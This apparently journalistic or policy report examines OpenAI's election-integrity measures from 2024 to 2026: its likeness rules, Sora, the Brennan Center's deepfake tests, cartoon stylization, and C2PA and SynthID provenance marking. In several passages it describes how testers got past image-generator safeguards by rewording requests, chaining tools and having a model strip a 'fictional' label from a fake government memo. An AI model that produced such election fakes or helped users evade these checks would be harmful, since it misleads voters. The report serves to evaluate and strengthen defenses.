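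OpenAI had a different rule for uploaded photographs. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), dated 22 July, forbade users to edit images of real people without the explicit consent of the people shown. A little oddly, this meant that a user needed a senator's consent to upload a press photo and have ChatGPT change the background, but not to generate a picture of the same senator by typing their name. The editing rule is probably the more important of the two for little-known candidates, because an image generator may not be able to produce their likeness without a photo.

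### The present rule on likenesses

OpenAI's main written rule is now a clause in its usage policies that prohibits using a person's likeness, including realistic pictures and voices, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI had adopted the clause by early October 2025 and kept its wording in the single set of policies it introduced later that month.

The clause applies to content that uses a real person's likeness without their consent and that viewers could mistake for real. DALL·E's refusals in 2024 depended only on whether the content used a real person's likeness. The table compares the two approaches for four requests.

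| Request | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of a senator asleep in a debate | ChatGPT refused | Allowed, unless it is campaign material |
| Realistic picture of the senator asleep | ChatGPT refused | ChatGPT may make it; using it to mislead is forbidden |
| Imitation of the senator's voice, without consent | OpenAI's voice-cloning tool was not public | Forbidden if listeners could take it for real |
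| Realistic picture of ballots in a bin | Forbidden, but possible after rewording | ChatGPT should return a cartoon |

OpenAI has moved most of the senator's protection from the product to the written policy. ChatGPT can check the picture it makes but not the caption someone later adds on social media, and whether a picture misleads often depends on its caption.

A case that CCDH described from August 2023 shows how difficult it is to separate satire from deception. An AI picture of Trump at a cookout seems to have started on a parody account, which mentioned that it was a parody only in its profile. Other accounts also posted the picture, and one post without a fact-check reached 369,500 views. The first user could have called it satire, but that defence looks weak under OpenAI's present wording because a realistic picture "could" confuse people as soon as it leaves the account. On that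 reading, much realistic satire of politicians would also break the rule, even though OpenAI said in 2025 that it wanted to make room for such speech.

In April 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, a more capable image generator. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) warns that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events, including political ones. OpenAI said such images violate its usage policies and described filters on requests, uploaded pictures and finished images, but it did not return to its blanket refusal of 2024.

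### Sora's rise and end

OpenAI previewed its video generator, Sora, in February 2024 and released it that December, a month after the US election, so the public had no OpenAI video tool during the 2024 campaign. Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, with a TikTok-like app where people could make short videos with sound and scroll through other people's.

The Sora app would depict living people only if they opted in, whereas ChatGPT would depict public figures unless they opted out. People opted in to Sora by creating a "cameo", a digital likeness that they could allow other users to put in videos. OpenAI justified the difference by citing the particular risks of very realistic video and audio, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). Reality Defender, a company that detects AI fakes, got around this rule and made deepfakes on Sora within a day of the app's release.

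The actor Bryan Cranston complained early on that users had put his likeness into videos without his consent. MPR News (2025) reported that Hollywood's leading talent agencies were the first to raise concerns. On 20 October 2025, OpenAI issued a joint statement on voice and likeness protections with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several agencies, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

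OpenAI at first let users depict dead people, even though they could not record a cameo. It paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), and said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. But *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, notes that OpenAI continued to allow videos of other dead celebrities. A video of a dead president endorsing a living candidate would not have needed anyone's consent under that rule, though it would have broken the ban on campaigning.

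Estates and talent agencies got quick results because they had staff to look for fakes and lawyers to complain about them, but most state legislative candidates have no such staff or lawyers.

A consent rule also doesn't cover fakes that show no real person. In October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims, and it produced 16. One showed an invented election official in Moldova destroying pro-Russian ballots. ChatGPT had failed in the same way in CCDH's test, where it blocked fake images of Biden and Trump but produced fake voting scenes.

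Months later, in March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was shutting down Sora. It closed the app in April, but developers were to keep access until September.

OpenAI named no safeguard specific to video in the 27 May text of its 2026 plan, probably because of the closure. The watermark and checking site it described were for images, and video came up only in the October update's line on scaled campaign messaging. Even that mention may have been a clarification, since OpenAI's help article defines such messaging as including "visual assets".

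Without the Sora app, OpenAI had much less video of its own to worry about. Its bans on election interference, impersonation and misuse of likenesses still cover videos, but they matter mostly for material that people take out of OpenAI's products. Someone could write a script or make a still picture with ChatGPT, then turn it into a video with another company's tool. OpenAI forbids this if the aim is to deceive voters, but would rarely be able to see it happening.

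### Why companies began to allow public figures

Other companies also loosened their rules. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University prompted six image and video generators to show 15 politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest, and Columbia Journalism Review published the results in October 2025. Of OpenAI's two products, Sora was highly restricted and made videos of people only through their cameos, while ChatGPT depicted about half of the 15, including Vance, Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York.

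Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, allowed images of everyone on the list. Meta AI blocked only images of Taylor Swift. Google's Gemini had been among the strictest tools until that month, when Google released a new image generator that allowed realistic pictures of Trump, Biden and others. Google and OpenAI had both refused such images a year earlier.

The Tow Center's scene, a politician at a protest, was mild. Such an image may be misleading, but it doesn't show a crime or a scandal, and some of the people on the list do attend protests. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a tool will depict a person at all than of whether it will help with a smear.

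CJR offers a political explanation for the change, arguing that technology companies find it easier to justify weaker protections when politicians use AI videos themselves. Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, had released an advert with AI scenes of himself driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. Trump had mocked Democratic leaders with an AI video, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had posted AI videos of Vance. Anika Collier Navaroli, a fellow at the Tow Center, worried that harmless uses like Cuomo's get people accustomed to a technique that will be "really bad when used in malicious ways".

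Commercial pressure is another likely cause, although CJR does not discuss it at length. Users refused by one company can go to another, and Grok was already letting them make almost anything. Deepfakes also had less effect on the 2024 election than many experts had feared, which weakened the case for refusing every picture of a politician.

### The Brennan Center's tests in 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran the most comprehensive test of election fakes before the midterms. From February to August 2026, its researchers examined whether chatbots resist election conspiracy theories, whether AI tools will create false evidence to support those theories, and whether chatbots can recognise such evidence.

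None of the six chatbots endorsed claims about rigged voting machines or mass voter fraud, even under pressure from researchers posing as people who sympathised with those claims. However, half of the answers contained a factual error or a bad citation, as the interviewer notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), a conversation with Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven co-authors.

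For the second part, the researchers asked chatbots to help them plan convincing fakes and then to write a hundred prompts for image, video and audio tools. All the chatbots helped with the planning, but most refused to write the prompts because the results would spread disinformation. Only Grok wrote them, which was enough because the researchers could use its prompts on any tool.

Every tool they tried produced convincing fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) lists fakes showing a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Norden was particularly struck by the text in fake documents, which had often given them away a few years earlier. Some tools also added convincing, unrequested details, such as government seals.

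Refusals were often partial. Ahmed describes a case in which a video company's tool drew the requested scene but left out the one detail that suggested fraud, and a second company's chatbot then added it. The researchers got the picture they wanted even though each company could have claimed to have a safeguard. Most chatbots also failed to recognise AI-made images, including their own. Ahmed (2026) found the same weakness again in October, in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*.

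ChatGPT "occasionally" produced realistic fakes in these first tests, according to Ahmed. The most revealing failure came from a difference between its two modes. The slower "thinking" mode, which works through a request before answering, refused to make a fake Department of Homeland Security memo. It offered one labeled as fictional instead, and would not remove the label. The fast mode, which answers almost at once, removed the label on request.

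OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 suggests why the modes behaved differently. OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, while the fast mode tends to make what the user asked for and relies on filters to block harmful images. In OpenAI's own test, which used prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 22% of the fast mode's pictures broke the rules before filtering, compared with 6.7% of the thinking mode's. With filtering, under 1% of the pictures from either mode would have broken the rules and still reached the user.

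OpenAI concluded that the fast mode was not weaker overall, which can be true even though the Brennan Center found a real gap. OpenAI's test averaged over everything it forbids, including violence and sexual content, and a low average can hide a weakness on fake government documents. Both modes also contributed to the memo. The thinking mode made a version that was safe only while its label stayed on, and the fast mode then removed the label, treating the request as one to tidy up a document.

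After the study appeared in August, the researchers contacted all the major AI companies. Norden followed up in September with *The Second AI Election*, written with David Evan Harris. It reported that tests of six popular models showed users could easily bypass the models' election safeguards (Norden and Harris, 2026).

The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found real safety improvements at only one of six companies, almost certainly OpenAI, judging by Ahmed's description. ChatGPT now consistently answered the election fraud prompts with cartoons. When asked for the Homeland Security memo, the fast mode drew a cartoon of it and the thinking mode refused, so OpenAI had closed the gap.

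Two competitors' safeguards had got worse. Meta AI made an image of a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text. Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, though an invisible one remained, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The other companies had changed little.

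These tests measure what a determined user can obtain, but EconoTimes points out that they don't measure how many voters saw such images or whether the images changed anyone's vote.

### Cartoons in place of photographs

The Brennan Center's researchers received cartoons because of image stylization, which OpenAI announced on 20 October. It applies to requests for images that depict election interference or may discourage people from voting. If a user asks for a photo of an election worker throwing away ballots, ChatGPT should draw an illustration instead. OpenAI wanted to reduce the risk that people would mistake an invented scene for documentary evidence, while still allowing illustration and social commentary.

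For that purpose, a cartoon has advantages over a refusal. A teacher can use a cartoon of ballot stuffing in a lesson on the 1800s. Nobody will mistake it for security-camera footage, so it doesn't work as fake evidence, and a person who wanted some has less reason to keep rewording the request than after a refusal. The safeguard also covers the voting scenes that ChatGPT handled worst in 2024.

But the safeguard only works when ChatGPT recognises what the picture is about. OpenAI did not explain in its post how ChatGPT detects that a scene depicts interference. Some of the fakes in CCDH's test, such as a closed building or a man near a school, looked ordinary without their context. A user could request such a picture without mentioning an election and add the false story in a caption. The Brennan Center's October result is encouraging, but its researchers reran their earlier prompts, and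 a filter that does well on known prompts can do worse on new ones.

A cartoon can also mislead voters. A drawing of a ballot box with the wrong election date would do about as much damage as a photorealistic version. OpenAI's policies forbid such images, but the cartoon style does nothing to prevent them, because stylization is aimed at fake evidence and false voting instructions don't need to look like evidence. Someone could also take the cartoon to another company's tool and ask for a realistic version, much as the Brennan Center's researchers used one tool to restore what another had left out.

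The largest gap concerns candidates. Stylization as OpenAI describes it would not apply to a fake picture of a candidate drunk at a party, because the picture doesn't depict election interference or obviously discourage voting. On 28 October, eight days after the announcement, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator had produced pictures conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

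In CCDH's 2024 test, the equivalent figure for ChatGPT was zero. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because the two organisations used different prompts and NewsGuard tested midterm candidates, while CCDH tested two presidents whose names any filter would include. Still, a change of that size is hard to explain by method alone, and it fits OpenAI's March 2025 decision to stop blocking public figures. OpenAI had improved its handling of fake ballots by the midterms, but its protection for candidates was probably weaker than in 2024.

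## Marking and checking AI-made images

ChatGPT now makes realistic pictures of many politicians, so viewers need another way to tell that a picture is fake. Both of OpenAI's plans rely on provenance, information about where content came from and which tool made it. The 2024 plan had the C2PA record and the DALL·E classifier. The 2026 plan kept the record and added the SynthID watermark and a public checker.

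### The signed record in 2024

The record follows a standard from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which software companies, camera makers and online platforms have adopted. For a DALL·E 3 image, it worked like this:

1. OpenAI's system wrote down which app and tool had made the image, along with actions such as edits or a change of file format.
2. It calculated a fingerprint of the image, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes the picture, and added it to the record.
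3. OpenAI signed the record with a secret cryptographic key.
4. The signed record went into the image file as metadata, next to the picture data.
5. Anyone could later open the file in a C2PA reader, which recalculated the fingerprint and checked the signature against OpenAI's public certificate.

If both checks passed, the record came from OpenAI and nobody had altered the image since. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gives an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to put a Santa hat on a cartoon caterpillar, and the record then lists the edit as well as the original image.

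OpenAI acknowledged that people could remove the record, though they could not easily fake or alter it. This is a weakness in elections, because someone spreading a fake photo of a candidate has good reason to remove the record and usually no reason to forge one.

### The DALL·E classifier

OpenAI noted in a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that works on standards for AI-made media, that few browsers and platforms read this kind of metadata. It also thought motivated people could evade the watermarks of the time fairly easily. So it built a classifier, a program that examines the picture itself without needing anything attached to the file. "Election concern is absolutely driving a bunch of this work," OpenAI's David Robinson told the Wall Street Journal, as Quartz reported.

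In OpenAI's internal tests, an early version of the classifier recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than about 0.5% of non-AI images. Compression, cropping and changes in colour saturation had little effect on it, but other changes made it less accurate. It also flagged 5% to 10% of images from other companies' generators as DALL·E's.

Because the classifier sometimes mistakes other generators' pictures for DALL·E 3's, many of its flags could be wrong. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 pictures, of which 100 came from DALL·E 3, 900 from other generators and 9,000 from cameras. At the published rates, the classifier would correctly flag 98 DALL·E 3 pictures. It would also flag 45 to 90 pictures from other generators and up to 45 photographs. If it flagged all 45 photographs, only about half of its flags would be right. Most of the wrongly flagged pictures might still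 be AI-made, but the newsroom couldn't report that OpenAI's tool had made them.

In its January plan, OpenAI promised access for testers, including journalists, platforms and researchers. In May it opened applications to a first group that included research labs and research-oriented journalism non-profits. The company had reason to be careful because it had already withdrawn a classifier for AI-written text that missed its accuracy goals, according to Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*.

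OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the classifier as an initial research preview that informed the new public checker. The checker instead looks for marks that OpenAI put in the file. Relying on marks was probably the right choice. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five leading detectors for NewsGuard and found that together they called 13% of authentic images AI-generated, and that one of them was wrong 40% of the time.

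### The watermark and the public checker

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced that images from ChatGPT, Codex and its developer interface would carry Google's SynthID watermark as well as C2PA metadata. The metadata holds more detail than the watermark, such as the history of edits, but the watermark is part of the picture and can survive when the metadata is lost. OpenAI had also gained "conforming" C2PA product status, which gives other platforms a trusted way to read its records and pass them on.

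The same announcement introduced the public checker as a preview. A user uploads one file, and OpenAI reports whether it contains the company's C2PA data, its SynthID mark or neither. OpenAI added support for audio files at the end of July and let developers build the check into their own software.

Google opened a wider checker, SynthID.com, on 7 October, less than four weeks before the midterms. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, described it as a standalone platform for content from Google and its partners. It covered images and videos from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). Apple's models were due to join "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*).

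### How SynthID marks an image

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's watermarking system, which uses two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns an almost identical one with a hidden pattern in its pixels. The decoder judges whether a picture contains the pattern, without needing the original. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can offer the watermark to a company with a completely different image generator, as it did with OpenAI.

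The goal of the training can be written in one line:

minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

*x* is an image, *f* is the encoder and *g* is the decoder, which should output +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one. *τ* is a random everyday change, such as cropping or compression, and *ℓ* is the penalty for a wrong output. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms, both averaged (E) over many images and changes. The condition at the end limits how different (*d*) the marked image may look from the original.

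Google tests that limit by having its developers compare the original and the marked version side by side and try to pick the marked one. They aim for a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% that guessing would give.

After training, Google sets a cut-off for the decoder's score based on how many false alarms it will accept. In a published comparison, Gowal and colleagues set every system to wrongly flag one in 1,000 unmarked images, then measured how many marked images each system missed after the images were altered in various ways. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners missed the fewest on average, and its marks were also the hardest to see. Google ran this test itself, and a mark that survives well on average may still be destroyed by a particular change.

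Gowal and colleagues say that some images, such as black-and-white pictures, sparse drawings and logos with a few flat colours, are harder to watermark invisibly or hold a more fragile watermark. This could matter for elections, because a fake government memo is mostly black text on white paper and OpenAI's new election cartoons may have large areas of flat colour. OpenAI has not said whether its watermark is weaker on either kind of image.

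The watermark can also carry a short code, which Google uses to tell models and users apart. OpenAI's checker probably relies on such a code, since it reports only SynthID watermarks from OpenAI.

Gowal and colleagues regard perfect security against deliberate attacks as impossible and try to make attacks difficult and expensive. One defence they discuss is limiting how often people can query the decoder. A public checker makes that harder, because a forger can edit a picture, upload it, see whether the mark is still there and try again. OpenAI accepted some of this risk when it opened the checker, but it had little choice if voters were to use the watermark.

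### One picture from ChatGPT to the checker

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a candidate speaking to a nearly empty hall, then posts it as a news photo. The table shows what happens to the picture up to the point where a sceptical voter checks it.

| Step | C2PA record | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The user downloads the file from ChatGPT | Present and valid | Present |
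| The user takes a screenshot | Lost, because the phone writes a new file | Should survive, because the screenshot copies the pixels |
| The user crops out the edge of the hall | Still missing | Should survive unless very little of the picture remains |
| A social network shrinks and compresses the picture | Still missing | Should survive, though probably weaker |
| The voter saves it and uploads it to the checker | Not found | Probably found |

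The checker would then show the voter that the picture came from OpenAI's tools. In 2024, the screenshot would have removed the picture's only mark, and the voter would have had no public OpenAI tool to check it with.

If the user had cropped the original file instead of a screenshot, the effect on the C2PA record would depend on the editing software. A program that supports the standard can add the crop to the record and sign the new version. Most other programs would delete the record or leave one that no longer matches the picture.

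The table uses "should" because Google designed the watermark to withstand one random everyday change of reasonable strength, and this picture has gone through three in a row. OpenAI also gives no detection rate for its marked images in its announcement or help article. It says only that positive results are rarely wrong, which is less informative than the figures it published for the classifier in 2024.

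A watermark has helped expose at least one fake image in real politics. In the summer of 2026, a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely after he fell ill. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The mark was still readable after people had taken screenshots and shared them on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. But Snopes found it only after the picture had spread, so many people presumably saw the fake and never saw the correction.

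### When the checker finds nothing

When OpenAI's checker finds no mark, the result is inconclusive. An OpenAI image can lack a detectable mark because someone removed the metadata and the watermark degraded, or because the image was made before OpenAI began adding marks.

The larger problem is that many fakes never had a mark the checker could find. Novak used Grok to make a picture of Donald Trump, Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace, then uploaded it to SynthID.com. The site found no watermark and called it "unlikely" that a SynthID partner's AI had made the picture, but added that another company's tool might have. This was correct, but a real photograph would have produced the same result. Novak worries that plenty of people will see no watermark and assume the picture is real.

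So a negative result makes it less likely that the picture came from ChatGPT or Gemini, but it could still have come from any tool that doesn't mark its images. A person planning election fakes can choose one of those tools. The Brennan Center's tests showed that they were plentiful, since every tool its researchers tried made convincing fakes.

According to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), marking AI-made images reduces the risks to society, but providers often want to let customers create content that shows no sign of AI. New laws in California and the European Union began to discourage this on 2 August 2026. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS then examined 13 companies' tools. Seven companies appeared to have no public detector. Among the other six, only one detector recognised all the images from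 its own company's tool.

People can't reliably identify AI-made images by eye. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das, reports results published by the research group Epoch AI. US adults recognised images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but did little better than chance with images from models released since 2025.

### When the checker finds a mark

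A positive result is much stronger evidence, but it shows only that OpenAI's tools processed the file, not that the picture is false. If a campaign asks ChatGPT to brighten a real photograph of a rally, the new version should carry OpenAI's marks, and an opponent could use the result to claim that the crowd never existed.

Google's detector also appears to have mislabelled genuine pictures. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that it had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. A few such errors can do real damage in a campaign because they give politicians grounds to dismiss authentic but embarrassing photos.

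Several other failures involved checking for SynthID through the Gemini chatbot. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) repeatedly asked Gemini about an image that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first said that Google's AI had been used on the image, but in a later test said that it had not. In *Warning*, written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) described similar contradictions about one video, with false positives and false negatives under certain conditions.

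The mistake here may come more from the chatbot than from the watermark. Gemini has to put the detector's result into words, and it can mix up results or add to them. Before trying Grok, Novak had made a first version of the Grimace picture with Google's tools and uploaded it to Gemini, which correctly identified it as AI-made or edited. Gemini then described the picture as based on a real photo of Trump and Paxton taken in Florida in March 2024, but Novak could find no such photo. A separate checking page with a fixed set of answers avoids that kind of mistake.

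### Video, audio and text

The protection is uneven across media, and images have by far the most.

| Medium | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | C2PA data; classifier for selected testers | C2PA data and SynthID; public checker |
| Video | Sora not public until December, after the US election | Sora closed; checker does not list video |
| Audio | Watermark in Voice Engine, a limited preview | SynthID on supported audio; public checker |
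| Text | Watermark developed but not released | Marking announced for the EU only |

OpenAI put visible watermarks on Sora's videos, so people could see the mark without uploading anything. A robocall would be hard to check, because the person who answers would have to record it first and phone lines remove much of the sound. OpenAI has given no results for such recordings.

In August 2024, OpenAI explained its hesitation about watermarking text. It said its watermark was highly accurate and survived paraphrasing, but anyone could defeat it by translating the text, having another model rewrite it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between all the words and then deleting those characters. OpenAI also feared that the watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

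In October 2026, OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act, but it announced nothing similar for the United States. A false text-only post about polling hours could therefore circulate before the midterms without any mark from OpenAI.

### Whether social networks show the data

Most people will never upload a picture to a checker. Far more voters would learn that an image is AI-made if social networks read the marks automatically and displayed a label. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to run on most of the content that people share on the web, so Google designed its system for that use. OpenAI's developer access allows the same kind of automatic check on OpenAI's own images.

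Social networks have been slow to adopt these marks. In 2024 OpenAI described adoption by browsers and platforms as growing but still limited. Two years later The Verge (2026) said platforms still needed to display the information clearly and suggested that checks built into browsers could help on sites that don't. In its 2026 plan OpenAI said it was "happy to partner" with social media companies that want to use the marks when deciding which civic content to recommend, but it announced no agreements with them.

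California has extended its AI transparency law to large online platforms (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026), so platforms may have less choice about whether to show labels. For the 2026 midterms, though, OpenAI could mark a picture but could not control whether voters saw a label.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

When an image has no label, many people find it easiest to ask a chatbot whether it is AI-made. The Brennan Center had already found that most chatbots failed to recognise AI-made election images, even ones they had generated themselves. It tested the chatbots again after California's law began requiring companies to put provenance data in their images, and published the results on 5 October.

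The chatbots still failed. Ahmed says this is because most of them didn't check for the digital labels that the law requires. The companies had been told to mark their images and offer detectors, but neither helps a chatbot that never runs a detector. It has to judge the picture by its appearance.

Chatbots are poorly suited to checking images. Alon Yamin, who runs the detection company Copyleaks, told AFP that they learn mainly from patterns in language and lack the specialised visual understanding for the task, as NDTV reported. His company sells a competing product, but a 2025 test by the Tow Center supports his view. The center asked seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, to verify ten news photographs, and all seven failed to identify correctly where the pictures came from, according to RNZ (2025).

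Chatbots sometimes assess AI-made images more accurately once a fact-checker has published an article they can find. In a trial with AI-made images of Earth, Full Fact found that Grok and one Gemini model corrected themselves after its article appeared, while two other Gemini models kept giving wrong information. Fact-checkers would not have time to publish such an article about a fake released the night before an election.

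Companies could fix the problem the Brennan Center found fairly quickly, because the detectors already exist and a chatbot could run one whenever a user uploads a picture. Until they do, a voter with a suspicious image is better off using OpenAI's and Google's checking pages, though neither would have identified Novak's picture from Grok.

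## Voting information, from a link in 2024 to built-in answers in 2026

Voters can also get false information when nobody is trying to deceive them. If ChatGPT gives someone the registration deadline from an earlier election, that person may register too late to vote. In 2024 OpenAI dealt with this risk mainly by sending people to other websites. In 2026 it brought election data into ChatGPT and had the chatbot answer directly.

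### The pointers of 2024

In 2024, ChatGPT showed a link to CanIVote.org when it recognised certain procedural questions, such as where to vote. The National Association of Secretaries of State runs the site, and in most US states the secretary of state is the chief election official. The site mostly directs visitors to a state's election office after they choose a topic and a state, so ChatGPT users still needed a few more clicks to find a polling place.

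A similar link to the European Parliament's site suited the June 2024 European election well, because the EU's 27 member countries have different rules on registration, postal voting and voting from abroad.

Starting on election day, ChatGPT responded to questions about the US results with a message that named The Associated Press and Reuters among the sources to check. OpenAI had good reason to avoid answering, because a language model learns from text that predates its release. Without the search function, which most users still lacked, ChatGPT couldn't know who had won.

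After the vote, OpenAI estimated that about 1 million ChatGPT responses pointed to CanIVote.org in the month before the election, and that about 2 million carried the message about results on election day and the day after.

Both numbers are small relative to ChatGPT's user base at the time, which was more than 200 million people a week. A million responses in a month is at most one for every 200 of them. Many of those users lived abroad and had no reason to ask about an American polling place, so a fairer comparison is with US adults who had tried ChatGPT. Pew's surveys suggest there were very roughly 60 to 90 million of them by then. Even if each of the million responses went to a different person, only 1% to 2% of those adults saw one.

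Few people may have asked ChatGPT how to vote, or ChatGPT may have failed to show the link to many who did. The count isn't enough to tell, because it includes only the responses that gave the link, not all the questions that should have prompted it. It also doesn't measure how many people followed the link, and some who saw it presumably ignored it.

The message about results appeared about a million times a day, about 30 times the average daily rate for the CanIVote link. Procedural questions probably also clustered near election day, so the gap that day was likely smaller. Still, many more people seem to have asked ChatGPT who had won than how to vote, which may be one reason OpenAI later licensed live vote counts.

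### Where the answers come from in 2026

In its 2026 plan, OpenAI relied on two outside suppliers of election data and on ChatGPT's own web search.

| Type of question | Source of the answer | Where it applies | When it started |
|---|---|---|---|
| How, when and where to vote | Democracy Works | United States | Live by 20 October 2026 |
| Vote counts | The Associated Press | United States and Brazil | Live by 20 October 2026; counts appear after polls close |
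| Everything else | Web search, with links to sources | Worldwide | Open to all users since February 2025 |

Democracy Works, a nonprofit that also runs the election reminder service TurboVote, supplies OpenAI with election data through its Elections API, an interface that other companies' software can use to look up the information. Democracy Works (2026) says the data include voting locations, ballot information, registration help and ID requirements. They cover federal, state and local elections, down to school boards, for jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people. A resident of a village of 2,000 should therefore get details of a US Senate election, but perhaps not of the village council election.

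Democracy Works staff keep watching for changes. If an emergency on election day forces a county to move a polling place or extend its hours, the organisation aims to get the change to affected voters quickly. This makes it a clearly better source than a model's training data, which may be months old. It should also be better than an ordinary web search, which can easily return a page from the previous election.

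Two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI reported that the feature was live "across languages". Some states, including Texas, close voter registration about 30 days before an election. If the feature launched only shortly before OpenAI's announcement, it came too late to help people register in those states, and they had to rely on what ChatGPT found on the web.

The AP agreement began on 27 May 2026 and runs through the 2028 presidential election. AP will supply vote counts for national, state and local races "in major American cities", according to its announcement in Awesome Capital's *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026). Users may therefore still have to visit a rural county's website for the results of its sheriff's race.

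AP's announcement was about US results, but OpenAI also uses AP's counts for Brazil. Brazil held the first round of its general election on 4 October, before the October update. In the United States, OpenAI was mostly catching up with its biggest rival, Google, which signed an agreement for AP's live data in 2020, according to MediaPost.

If someone asks who won and ChatGPT gives live vote totals, they may mistake a partial count for the final result, a risk that the 2024 message avoided. Counties report at different speeds, and some count many mail ballots late, so a candidate who leads on election night can still lose. OpenAI noted in its October update that election officials remain the authority on certified results, but a user who sees a ten-point lead may not consider whether the result has been certified.

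The 2026 plan offers much less for countries other than the United States and Brazil. OpenAI promised only to keep refining how web search finds helpful information and links to sources. It named no data supplier for these countries and did not mention pointers to official sources like the one for European voters in 2024.

### A direct answer in place of a link

A direct answer is more useful to most voters than a link. A nurse who asks on a break where she can vote early wants a nearby address, and she may give up if she has to click through more pages to find it. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post investigation by Schaul and Duncan (2026), Jevin West said people should check with official sources, "but that's not where consumers are going". West co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public.

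On the other hand, a link left most of the responsibility with election officials. If a state's website listed the wrong polling place, that was the state's mistake. When ChatGPT gives the address, several things have to go right first:

1. Democracy Works has to learn of any change and update its data.
2. ChatGPT has to recognise that the user is asking about voting procedures and look up the data.
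3. It has to match the user's location to the right jurisdiction.
4. It has to put the information into a sentence, in the user's language, without dropping an exception or adding something false.

Democracy Works can fix mistakes in the first step, but the later steps depend largely on OpenAI's product. The 2024 link needed only the second step. If ChatGPT missed a question, the user was no worse off than without the safeguard.

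OpenAI kept part of the old approach as a backup. It says the built-in answers include links to official election sources. Schaul and Duncan also found that ChatGPT adds a separate link below its responses to many election questions, to a partner's website with verified information. West called this a step in the right direction but thought disclaimers were of limited use. Few people will check an answer that looks complete, and the people most likely to be misled have the least reason to doubt it.

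Even so, OpenAI probably made the right choice, because by 2026 the realistic alternative was an answer from web search, not a bare link. ChatGPT was already answering questions about voting this way, and it sometimes relied on poor websites. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, it cited myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated, and repeated the site's error about which congressional district the county is in. The site's operator told the *Post* that it was "a small beta site" and that he was "just a guy with a laptop". Answers from data that specialists maintain with election officials should be more reliable.

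Relying on one supplier also makes that supplier a political target. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, objected that Democracy Works had received money from Open Society, George Soros's main funding network, and from Pierre Omidyar. Both men are liberal billionaires. The funding isn't evidence that the data are wrong or slanted, since a registration deadline is the same for every party and anyone can check it against the state's website. But some conservative voters may trust an answer less if they know it came from Democracy Works. CanIVote.org, by contrast, belonged to an association of officials from both parties. The links to official sources also matter because they let doubtful voters check the answers.

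### GPT-4 in January 2024

The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organisation Proof News and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, tested five AI models in January 2024, the month OpenAI published its first plan. More than 40 election officials and AI experts asked each model 26 questions that a voter might ask, then rated the 130 answers in teams. An answer counted as inaccurate if more than half of the team thought it was.

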